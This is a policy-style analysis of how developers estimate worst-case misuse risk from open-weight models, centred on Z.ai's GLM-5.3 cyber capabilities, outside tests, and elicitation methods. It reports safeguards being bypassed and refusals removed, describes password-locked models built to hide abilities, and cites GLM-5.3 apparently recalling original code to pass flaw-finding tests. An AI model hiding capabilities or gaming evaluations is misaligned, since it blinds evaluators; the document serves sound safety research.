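Z.ai's model card contains many capability scores but no results from the safety evaluation. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation, but not who they were, what they tested or what they found. Neither the card nor the launch reports mention testing a version of the model with its refusals removed or with further training in cyberattacks. It is therefore unknown whether Z.ai estimated the worst-case risk, or what result would have led it to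 keep the weights private. The risk framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI came later.

It is also unclear what changed in the weights. Z.ai could have used the two weeks to train stronger refusals, but the cyber scores in the card published with the weights are identical to those from August 14. Either the company did not rerun those tests or the model's ability had not changed. Refusal rates from before and after the delay would have shown whether the added work affected the released model.

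### Tests of the published model

On September 29, Anthropic published the most detailed outside test, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. The difference could easily be chance. In the joint government assessment in July, neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 had produced a complete exploit on any of the 41 tasks.

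Researchers working with GLM-5.3 also found previously unknown flaws. In one session, the model combined several browser flaws to read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. The smaller Flash model built an attack from two publicly known flaws. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

GLM-5.3 refused direct harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models did, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. But Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They also modified a copy to stop it from refusing, after which it refused only 6% of harmful requests and still performed most normal tasks. Z.ai could have run this kind of test and published the results during the delay.

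Anthropic sells competing closed models and was calling for regulation at the time, so it had an interest in an alarming result. But other testers support the main finding. CAISI published its own assessment on September 17, which found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports CAISI's estimate that the model was about four months behind leading US systems. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the earlier model matched a closed model released about four months before it. Z.ai therefore seems to have kept pace with the closed models without catching up.

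Japan's AI Safety Institute found on October 30 that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The finding agrees with Z.ai's own ExploitBench scores.

Irregular, the security company that had tested OpenAI's models, used the published weights to test GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios, GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of 10.

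Irregular also gives a reason to doubt scores for finding flaws. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that remembers the original code can compare it with the altered version. CyberGym uses known flaws in existing software, so memory may have helped there too, and blocking the web would not have prevented that. Memory can't explain the previously unknown flaws that Anthropic's researchers found.

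### The licence

The GLM-5.3 licence follows the permissive MIT licence almost word for word. Anyone may run, retrain, redistribute and sell the model. Z.ai added one condition, for companies that let customers run or fine-tune the model as a service. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion over 12 months, it must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The condition doesn't apply to finished products with GLM-5.3 built in, and GLM-5.3-Flash has the plain MIT licence.

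This could make a few very large cloud companies add safeguards to the versions they host. It doesn't stop a malicious user, who can run the model privately or use a smaller host. The licence doesn't require anyone to keep the model's refusals, so someone could publish a copy without them and still comply.

GLM-5.3 is also easier to run than Kimi K3. At half a byte per weight, its 753 billion weights take up about 377 gigabytes, roughly a quarter of what K3 needs. Even so, Tom's Hardware thinks running a modified copy at a useful speed would take enormous computing power. That would exclude most individuals, but not a well-funded group or someone who rents the processors. By September 2, noze had counted 94,403 downloads of GLM-5.3 and 441,348 of Flash, along with compressed versions made by other people.

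### Whether the delay helped defenders

Supporters of the delay can point to Z.ai's defensive work. Z.ai said its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, and it opened a public register to track their disclosure. It also offered to scan open-source projects. Anthropic had given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview months earlier, but many small projects were not among them. The delay was worthwhile for any project that got early access to GLM-5.3 and fixed a serious flaw in those two weeks.

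However, two weeks is very little time to fix so many flaws. Z.ai had publicly disclosed only 53 of them at launch, about 2%, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. It kept the rest secret while it notified the projects. Security researchers commonly allow 90 days for a fix before they publish a flaw, and users then have to install the fix. Z.ai has not said how many flaws had been fixed by August 28, which would be the best measure of what the delay achieved.

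Z.ai also published the Flash weights before the two weeks were over, although it turned out that Flash could build attacks from known flaws. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

The evidence therefore suggests that the pause did little to change how dangerous the public weights are. It gave some defenders a short head start and set a precedent that other Chinese developers may follow. A longer delay, tied to the number of flaws fixed, would have helped more, but only against flaws already found, because an attacker can use the model to look for new ones.

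### How much training added to GLM-5.2

Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows pretraining. Comparing the two models therefore gives a rare measure of how much a skilled team can improve an existing model. The first five rows below are Z.ai's figures, and the last is Anthropic's.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
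|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, two-hour budget | 29 of 869 | 105 of 869 |
| ExploitGym, six-hour budget | 39 of 869 | 130 of 869 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 (long tasks at a command line) | 4.6% | 28.3% |
| Anthropic's internal exploit test | 0 of 100 | 4 of 100 |

The gains are largest on the harder tasks. GLM-5.3 more than tripled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitGym, while OpenAI's cyber training had improved gpt-oss by no more than the margin of error. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 59 days after publishing the GLM-5.2 weights. If Z.ai had used the gpt-oss result in June to predict how much further training could improve GLM-5.2, it would have badly underestimated the gain.

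Several differences weaken this comparison. Z.ai can build a leading model itself, and OpenAI excluded such groups from its assumed adversaries. Z.ai has not published the cost of the training, which may have been far above OpenAI's seven-figure limit. GLM-5.2 also has more than six times as many weights as gpt-oss-120b and was a much better agent before this training. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 security puzzles, whereas Z.ai used a large and varied set of tasks, many of them built by AI agents. The tests also differed, so a gain on ExploitGym can't be converted into points on OpenAI's puzzles.

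Z.ai may also have had a better starting point than an outsider. In June it released the weights of the finished GLM-5.2, refusals included, and it does not appear to have published the base model separately. An adversary would therefore have had to start from the finished model, as OpenAI's testers nearly did with gpt-oss. DeepLearning.AI's article describes GLM-5.3 as a fine-tuned GLM-5.2, but Z.ai's statement that the two models share a base would also be true if Z.ai had returned to an earlier checkpoint.

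But Z.ai was trying to build a better product for programmers, not the most dangerous model possible. Its model card describes the cyber ability as "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. This is only partly right, since Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws. Z.ai was apparently surprised by how much better the model became at exploiting them. The model's scores on long programming tasks rose at the same time, which fits the earlier explanation that weak general agency had held gpt-oss back. Because Z.ai trained both skills together, we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed. An adversary who cared only about attacks could spend the whole training budget on them.

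*CyberFactory* is closer to the case of an outsider working with someone else's weights. It trained Qwen 3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, on security tasks and raised its CyberGym score from 29.6% to 58.1%. Both versions had the same software and one-hour limit, so the gain came from the training. Part of the gain may be speed rather than new ability, because a model that has practised the procedure wastes less of the hour. Even so, the result shows that specialised training can add much more to a strong open model than OpenAI found with gpt-oss.

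Some of GLM-5.3's advantage was also available without any training. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) describes software that runs several copies of a model in parallel and guides them through the stages of an attack. With this software, GLM-5.2 solved 79 of the 225 ExploitGym tasks it attempted, compared with 39 of all 869 in the ordinary set-up. GLM-5.3 also improved, solving 157 of 485. The percentages aren't comparable because the two models attempted different numbers of tasks and the selections may have been easier than the full test. But GLM-5.2 solved twice as many tasks as before while attempting about a quarter as many, and anyone could have downloaded its weights since June.

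## How much elicitation is enough

Testers have gone to very different lengths to draw dangerous capability out of open-weight models. The table compares the main cases.

| Model | Assumed adversary and budget | Method | Capability trained? | Compared with | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Skilled group that can't build an equal model; seven figures in US dollars | Removed refusals, then reinforcement learning with a browser or security tools | Yes | o3 and, in biology, three open models | METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang reviewed the plan; SecureBio also ran tests |
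| Inkling | Not stated | Removed refusals | No | Existing open models | Four organisations tested Inkling separately |
| Apertus 1.5 | Not reported | Removed refusals, then tested by hand | No | The same model with its refusals | Outside testers had early access |
| Kimi K3 | Someone with initial access to a network; no budget stated | Prompting and tools on a hosted service | No, and refusals left in place | GLM-5.2 and leading US models | British and American institutes ran the tests |
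| GLM-5.3 | Not reported | Removed refusals after release | No | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic ran the tests |
| Filtered text models | Someone with a ready-made set of papers; about $100 of computing | Fine-tuning on the removed subject | Yes | An unfiltered twin | O'Brien and colleagues tested their own models |
| Evo 2 | Someone with a small set of the excluded viruses; about 29 processor-hours for one result | Fine-tuning and probing of hidden layers | Yes | A specialised tool and a protein model | Two outside teams ran the tests |

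OpenAI and Thinking Machines both call their results worst-case. Whether either is right depends on what an adversary could do that the testers did not.

### Floors and ceilings

If a tester gets a model to solve 40% of a set of dangerous tasks, someone else may still get it to solve 60%. The test result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. A worst-case estimate needs an upper bound, so a developer who bases one on the test has to argue that no plausible adversary would do much better than the tester.

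Suppose s(a) is the highest score that actor a could get from a model. The worst case is the largest s(a) among all the adversaries the developer considers plausible. The test measures only the tester's own score, s(T). To show that the worst case lies below a threshold H, the developer needs a margin m for which both of these statements hold:

s(a) ≤ s(T) + m, for every plausible adversary a

s(T) + m < H

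If a model scores 40% in testing and the developer has set a threshold of 60%, the developer has to show that no plausible adversary would beat the tester's score by 20 points or more. Neither the score nor the threshold shows how large this elicitation gap could be.

This problem also affects closed models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the research institute Mila, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic said that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could still rely on monitoring and account bans, but the developer of an open-weight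 model can rely only on its argument about the model's capability ceiling.

### A tester stronger than the adversary

OpenAI relied mainly on its own skill in reinforcement learning. Wallace and colleagues used the company's most effective methods to estimate what the most sophisticated actors could achieve. If OpenAI's staff couldn't bring gpt-oss to the High capability level with those methods, a group with worse methods and less experience probably couldn't either.

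This is a good argument as long as the tester is stronger in every way that matters. OpenAI was probably better than its assumed adversary at training models, but the adversary could use documents OpenAI had filtered out and websites it had blocked, and could spend years on the work instead of weeks.

A single tester also has to do better than the most successful of many adversaries, not just the typical one. Suppose 50 groups work on a model independently, and each has a 5% chance of finding a large improvement that the tester missed. The chance that at least one finds one is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Real groups read the same research, so their chances are not independent, and the true figure could be much lower.

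The British and American institutes couldn't make this argument for Kimi K3, because they had tested it only through a hosted service. Z.ai's adversaries could include other companies that train leading models, and few outside testers could claim to be stronger than those companies.

### When more effort stops helping

A tester can also increase the effort and track the score. If much more training adds almost nothing, the score may be close to the highest the model can reach. Wallace and colleagues plotted a biology score over the course of fine-tuning and found that taking a majority vote over more answers did not help.

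Such a plot can mislead if it doesn't cover a wide enough range of effort. Suppose a score rises by 3 points each time training increases tenfold. Between 900 and 1,000 steps it would rise by only 0.14 points and look flat, but an adversary who trained the model for 100 times as many steps would still gain 6 points. The tester should therefore multiply the effort at each stage instead of adding a fixed amount.

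Even a truly flat curve may only show the limit of one elicitation method. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, examined this by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They fine-tuned a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, so anyone testing it without the password would think it was weak. Because the researchers knew the model's true ability, they could measure how much of it further fine-tuning recovered without the password.

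The experiments tested models with about 7 billion weights on four main tasks: programming, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and multiple-choice questions on many subjects. For the tasks with long written answers, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, and 512 examples were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution.

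Training on one category of mathematics problem also restored performance on the others, often even when each category had its own password. Examples from a subject in which the researchers had hidden no abilities were much less effective. A tester may therefore not need examples of every dangerous task, but the examples need to come from a relevant area.

Fine-tuning failed in two situations that matter for worst-case tests. In one, the examples came from a mediocre model. The locked model became better than that model but often stayed far below its own true ability, however many examples the researchers added. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier version of Claude.

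The other failure occurred with reinforcement learning, which needs a way to grade answers but no good examples. It recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and code criticism, but did worse in mathematics because the locked model imitated a weak model that rarely produced a correct solution, leaving the training little to reward. It also failed when the locked model produced random text. In both situations, the score can level off while much of the ability remains hidden, so a plateau alone doesn't show that the tester has reached the model's limit.

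These results make OpenAI's cybersecurity finding somewhat more convincing. Fine-tuning gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger model did not help. If gpt-oss had a hidden ability to solve the puzzles, good examples would probably have brought it out. o3 also failed on the simulated networks, so OpenAI would have needed examples from human experts there. In biology, Wallace and colleagues relied on reinforcement learning and reported no similar check with expert solutions. Adding one would be useful, particularly for laboratory troubleshooting, where gpt-oss was furthest behind the experts.

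Greenblatt and colleagues count an ability as hidden only if some reasonable prompt could bring it out, so their experiments provide little evidence about abilities that an adversary adds with tools or a large amount of new training. Real hidden abilities may also be harder to find than ones researchers hid by fine-tuning. In a toy task, unlocking a model's ability took two to four times as much data when the model had learned to hide it from the start of training than when it had learned to hide it afterwards.

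### When different methods agree

If several methods reach about the same score, that is better evidence of a ceiling than a result from one method, because the methods may fail for different reasons. Reinforcement learning and imitation of a stronger model both added little to gpt-oss's score on the cybersecurity puzzles. But the same company ran both with similar software, so both could have fallen short for the same reason.

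Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how far different elicitation methods overlap. They took a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and applied eight unlearning methods, each a form of training intended to make a finished model forget the hazardous biology covered by the WMDP test. They saved each model at several points in its training and added one model published by other researchers, for a total of 65 versions. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that used prompts and six that changed the model's weights or internal activations.

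The scores for the original model and three of the unlearning methods show why the kind of attack matters:

| Version (WMDP biology score, %) | Before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

Representation rerouting, a form of circuit breaking, seemed to have removed nearly all the knowledge, and the prompt attacks recovered little of it. Fine-tuning restored almost all of it. TAR resisted fine-tuning much better, but the model could barely write fluently, so this resistance has little practical value.

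Che and colleagues found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked, so the attacks provided far fewer than 11 independent pieces of evidence. Fine-tuning on the dangerous subject differed most from the other attacks, and its two forms also differed from each other. Five failed prompt attacks are therefore weak evidence about what fine-tuning would do. Testers can get more independent evidence by choosing methods that have given different results in the past.

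Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering could predict the success of attacks that a tester hasn't seen. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of the two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a private prompt attack, whose details most of the researchers did not know. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 versions. Adding tampering results to a statistical model of the worst prompt attack raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83, so the model explained about 69% of the variation instead of 59%.

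Fine-tuning a closed model can give a cautious, though not certain, estimate of what users might achieve with prompts. Tse and colleagues, in the risk framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, go further and say that simulated tampering provides "tighter upper bounds". This is roughly true for an adversary who can only write prompts. An adversary with the weights can tamper too, perhaps with a method the tester didn't try, so for open-weight models the result is still only a lower bound on what an adversary could achieve.

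The experiment doesn't show how well one kind of tampering predicts another. It also covered only one small base model, and many of the 65 versions were snapshots of the same training run. Che and colleagues could tell that a score of 71% was a full recovery because they knew how the original model had performed. A developer testing how dangerous a new model could become has no such reference point.

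*TamperBench* could help with the missing prediction, because a researcher could set aside some of its attacks and check whether the others predict their results. The attacks include direct fine-tuning, attacks in several languages and harmless fine-tuning that weakens safeguards by accident. *TamperBench* measures both harmful answers and general ability after each attack, so an attack doesn't count as successful if the model stops refusing but also stops making sense. The check would be more informative about refusals than about new skills, since *TamperBench* measures general ability and not skill at biology or hacking.

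### A margin below the threshold

A developer who can't prove an upper limit on a model's capabilities can instead require the model to score well below the threshold, in case testers failed to elicit everything it can do. The margin has to be at least as large as the improvement an adversary could make on the testers' score.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues made an early attempt to measure such improvements. They reviewed published results on five ways to improve a finished model: giving it tools, prompting it better, building software around it, choosing among several answers, and generating better training data. To compare them, they estimated how much more computing the original training would have needed to produce the same gain. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a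 twentyfold one. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Training gpt-oss-120b cost $4.2 million by the earlier estimate. One percent of that is $42,000, and training with five times the computing would cost about $21 million. An adversary with a seven-figure budget could easily afford a fivefold gain if one were available for gpt-oss. But the review covered models from 2023, and developers now build many of these improvements into a model before releasing it. Multiplying the gains together could also overstate their combined effect, because two methods may fix the same weakness.

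More recent results are in test scores rather than equivalent computing, and the gains range from almost none for gpt-oss on security puzzles to 30 points for Z.ai's GLM models on ExploitBench. If a developer had set a threshold of 50% on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 would have seemed safe at 24.4%, more than 25 points below it, but GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold about two months later. Z.ai is a stronger adversary than most, but its result shows that a margin based on gpt-oss would have been far too small.

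Casper and colleagues call such unused potential a "capability overhang" and say that researchers don't understand it well in open-weight models. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. A developer who measures this increase on a small version should therefore expect a larger one in the full model.

The wider margin that Tse and colleagues suggest for open-weight models makes sense when the model is tested as released. If the tester has already removed the refusals and trained the model further, the margin should cover only the methods, data and time that the test left out. Otherwise, it would count the refusal removal and the training twice.

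The same margin in percentage points can also represent different amounts of real-world risk. A model's score might rise from 20% to 30% because it solves a few more easy tasks or because it gains the one skill an attacker was missing.

### Choosing the adversary

All these arguments depend on who counts as a plausible adversary. Tse and colleagues describe four levels of adversary. Ordinary users run a model without changing its weights and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers can modify a model with public software on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of the team that made the model.

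The developer of a closed model can try to keep some of these people out. Publishing the weights gives all of them the model, and if one professional team shares a modified copy, less skilled people can use it too. Evaluators estimating the risk from novices therefore can't assume that novices must modify the model themselves.

People who download a modified model get whatever the team trained into the weights, but not the team's laboratory, its judgement about which answers are wrong, or the hardware to run a very large model. The most capable groups may also not want to share their work. A state weapons programme would probably keep its modified model secret, while an amateur group or a company might publish one. A tester should therefore consider separately who modifies the model and who uses it. When estimating the risk from novices, the tester should assume that the model was modified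 by the most capable group likely to publish its work, and when estimating the risk from states, by the state itself.

Developers rarely describe potential attackers precisely. The threat-actor taxonomy examined the safety policies of 12 companies in April 2026. Magic, an AI company, gave an unusually specific description of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing to attack critical infrastructure. Others used undefined labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe an attacker at all. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly not published such information.

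The taxonomy, a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes six attributes that a tester should specify before starting:

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Writes prompts | Extends what the field thinks possible |
| Knowledge of the dangerous subject | None | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | One person or a very small cluster | Institution with 100 or more members |
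| Infrastructure | Public resources | Large, lasting facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months |

Separating the attributes helps because they don't always rise together. One example in the taxonomy is a small extremist cell with little money or equipment but a lot of specialist knowledge and time. A test designed for a generic "low-resource" adversary might allow too few attempts and assume too little knowledge to represent such a group.

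In the taxonomy, the adversary OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss would be at the second-highest level for both technical sophistication and money. The taxonomy also covers how well an adversary understands the dangerous subject, how many people it has and how long it will work, but Wallace and colleagues don't specify these.

One full attempt at The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2, so an adversary with $1,000 could pay for 21 attempts, one with $50,000 for nearly 1,100, and one with $1 million for more than 21,000. A tester who reports the success rate over 10 attempts is therefore assuming a limit on the adversary's money and time, even if the report doesn't mention it. If developers used the same taxonomy levels, readers could at least see when two of them had tested for different threats. The levels are only a proposal, though, and a group with $900,000 is not very different from one with $1.1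 million.

### Why the estimate ages

People can do more with a published model over time, even if its weights stay the same. Researchers release better agent software and training methods, the price of computing falls, and new scientific papers and security reports become training data. Stronger models can also generate training examples for weaker ones. A test from August 2025 can't account for improvements that appeared later. For example, new software for running several copies of GLM-5.2 has already doubled the number of exploit tasks it had solved, without changing its weights.

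Tse and colleagues recommend retesting a model whenever the developer makes an important change to its training data, training methods, design, tools or form of release. This helps before release, when a developer might otherwise reuse the safety result from an earlier version. After release, most of the important changes happen outside the company, so the developer would also need to retest after developments such as a new kind of agent software, a large public dataset in a dangerous subject, or a modified copy that performs much better than the original. Tse and colleagues suggest monitoring modified copies on public websites, though this can't reveal private ones.

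To allow for ageing, a developer could take an open model from a year ago, apply today's tools and training methods, and compare the result with the model's best score at release. If the score has risen by 12 points in a year, a new model that scores 8 points below the threshold and improves at the same rate would reach it after eight months. Progress won't be that regular, and a stronger model may gain more from the same tools. Even so, a margin based on several such comparisons would have more support than one based on judgement alone.

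The developer can also date the estimate and say how long it expects the conclusion to hold. If it keeps the modified weights from its own test, it can run them with new software every few months without retraining. A bad result would come too late to stop the release, but the developer could use it to warn defenders and change the margin for the next model. Tse and colleagues accept that if a published model later turns out to pose an unacceptable risk, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem.

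An estimate of a model's marginal risk may stay accurate longer than an estimate of its absolute risk. A better tool for running agents usually improves other open models too, so the new model's lead over them may stay about the same even as they all become more dangerous.

### What current guidance would accept

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls for tests of "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". Most guidance supports this in principle. Tse and colleagues say that testing under adversarial fine-tuning is necessary before an open release. Casper and colleagues compared four overviews and report that AISI's, from 2025, includes tampering tests among the safeguards for open weights. One of the other three leaves such tests out.

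Researchers disagree about what range of modifications is reasonable. Casper and colleagues want testers to consider every common way of changing a model, including merging it with other models, compressing it and altering its activations. They accept that trying every combination would cost too much, and that nobody yet knows which tests are redundant. OpenAI concentrated on reinforcement learning. AISI's published tests of open models used no further training, so they would not meet the standard that Tse and colleagues set. But AISI designed those tests to compare models, not to estimate a worst case.

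METR's review of gpt-oss focused on the quality of the elicitation. METR counts all four of its urgent requests about elicitation as implemented. This means that OpenAI fixed the main problems METR had found in the plan, not that METR judged the total effort sufficient. METR did not say how much training or compute would be enough.

Guidance also differs on which adversary to assume. Tse and colleagues propose measuring what a well-resourced actor could get from the weights, and their highest level includes groups with resources like the developer's own. OpenAI excluded anyone who could build an equal model, which suits an estimate of how much risk the release adds. Including such groups is safer when estimating absolute risk, because a company that can build its own model may still retrain someone else's and publish the result. Under Microsoft's policy, as quoted in the threat-actor taxonomy,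 testers should extrapolate from their own resources to those available to the adversary, but nobody has a reliable way to do this.

The sources also differ over outside checks. METR didn't repeat the experiment in its assessment, and it notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, calls this kind of assessment a "methodology review". Tse and colleagues say that auditors of open-weight models need full access to the weights and internal states. A methodology review can reveal a badly designed test, as METR's did with ProtocolQA, but only someone with access to the model can discover that a different method would have raised the score.

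Tse and colleagues would also adjust the testing effort to the model, with the most intensive tests for models that exceed the best closed models and simpler tests for those far behind them. This would spare small developers a seven-figure experiment. The approach requires care with models just behind the frontier, since GLM-5.2 was one of these before further training improved it so much.

Until a standard is agreed, a developer can set its own stopping rule before testing begins. It could, for example, continue until a tenfold increase in training raises the score by less than two points, at least two methods with different weaknesses agree, and an outside team with access to the weights has failed to beat the result in a month. The model's score would also have to be below the threshold by more than the largest gain that comparable models have shown after release. A developer that ran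 out of money before meeting these conditions would have to report the result as a lower bound.

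## From the estimate to the release decision

Once a developer has a worst-case estimate, it needs a rule for deciding whether to release the weights. An absolute test requires the modified model to stay below a fixed danger threshold, while a marginal test requires it to add little to what people can already do with existing models and tools. OpenAI applied both tests to gpt-oss, and both supported release. Thinking Machines relied mainly on the marginal test for Inkling.

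A model can pass the absolute test but fail the marginal one if it is far more capable than every other open model but still below the threshold. The reverse happens when a model only matches a dangerous one that is already in circulation.

### The case for marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made the best-known case for the marginal test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They objected to studies that showed an open model giving dangerous help without checking whether a search engine or a closed model would give the same help. They wanted researchers to start with a specific threat, estimate how serious it already is without open models, and take existing defences into account. Researchers should then ask how much risk open models add and how easily defenders could cope with it. They found that most earlier research on misuse had skipped some of these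 steps and so could not establish the marginal risk.

The steps matter because, for example, a model may write a more convincing phishing email but add little danger if mail filters and browsers still catch the malicious link.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, took a similar view in its July 2024 report on open-weight models. It wanted to avoid stricter rules for open models than for other technologies with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It found that the evidence neither justified restrictions at that time nor ruled them out for the future, so it advised the government to impose none yet, keep collecting evidence, and prepare to act if the risks grew. That advice was based on the models of 2024, which were much weaker than those of 2026.

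The marginal test is also easier to apply, because a tester can give two models the same questions and see which does better without knowing the score at which a model becomes dangerous. But the comparison's usefulness depends on the baseline, and Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

### How small steps add up

Suppose the danger threshold on some test is 60 points and the best open model scores 50. Four developers then release models one after another, each scoring 3 points more than the last.

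| Release | Score | Gain over the previous best | Gain over the original 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 53 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 56 | 3 | 6 |
| Third | 59 | 3 | 9 |
| Fourth | 62 | 3 | 12 |

If the marginal test allows gains of up to 5 points, all four releases pass, even though the fourth crosses the threshold. Gains of 1 point per release would only delay the crossing until the eleventh release, and each developer could still truthfully say that its own model had added almost nothing.

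Measurement error makes the problem worse. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.8, and a gain has to exceed roughly 5.5 points to be statistically significant. Each developer would therefore report no significant increase over the previous model. Only a comparison of the fourth model with the original would clearly show the total gain of 12 points.

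Developers could fix this by measuring every release against the same fixed baseline. If they allowed a total gain of 8 points over the original model, the third release would fail. Similarly, in biology, OpenAI compares the help a model provides with the help available from 2021 tools. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers regularly review whether the release threshold should change in light of the cumulative trend.

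Supporters of open release can reply that defences improve too. If better security raised the threshold by 1 point with each release, the fourth model would score 62 against a threshold of 64. But the fifth would score 65, and the threshold would also be 65, so the better security would allow only one more release. This reply works in the long run only if defences improve as fast as the models do.

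The absolute test can also seem unfair because it blocks the fourth developer, whose model adds no more than the others did, and rewards those who released early. That could encourage companies to rush their releases before the best open model reaches the threshold. A limit on the total gain has the same drawback, because the early releases use up the allowance.

### If a rival will release anyway

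A developer may argue that withholding its weights achieves nothing because a competitor will soon publish an equally dangerous model. This concern was realistic in the summer of 2026. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by July 27, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's about a month later. GLM-5.3 was better at building exploits, so if Moonshot had kept K3 private, attackers would have waited about a month for a stronger model.

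A delay still has some value because it prevents any extra harm the model would cause before the rival's model arrives. Defenders can also use the time, though a month is well short of the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw. The delay would be longer if Z.ai had waited too.

The main weakness of the argument is that two companies could each release their models because they expect the other to, even if both would have preferred that neither did. A company can avoid this by promising to withhold its model as long as its competitors withhold theirs, but it has to be able to see what they are doing.

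The argument also assumes that the rival's model is equivalent. A larger model that few people can run, or one that gains less from further training, isn't a full substitute. The developer would have to modify both models to find out, whereas OpenAI modified only its own.

Evidence about what rivals will do is mixed. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that DeepSeek did not appear to have done any safety testing before releasing its v3.2 model in late 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only about 31 (3.6%) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*.

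But several of these companies became more cautious in late 2026. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before release, as Moonshot had done with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A developer can therefore no longer assume that its rivals will publish whatever they build.

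### What the written rules require

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is mainly an absolute test, because a model that reaches High capability needs strong safeguards whatever its competitors can do. It also covers modified models. Under the framework, testers should match their methods to the access attackers will have, for example by fine-tuning a model whose weights OpenAI plans to release. OpenAI decides how much fine-tuning is enough and sets the thresholds, which are unpublished.

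The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

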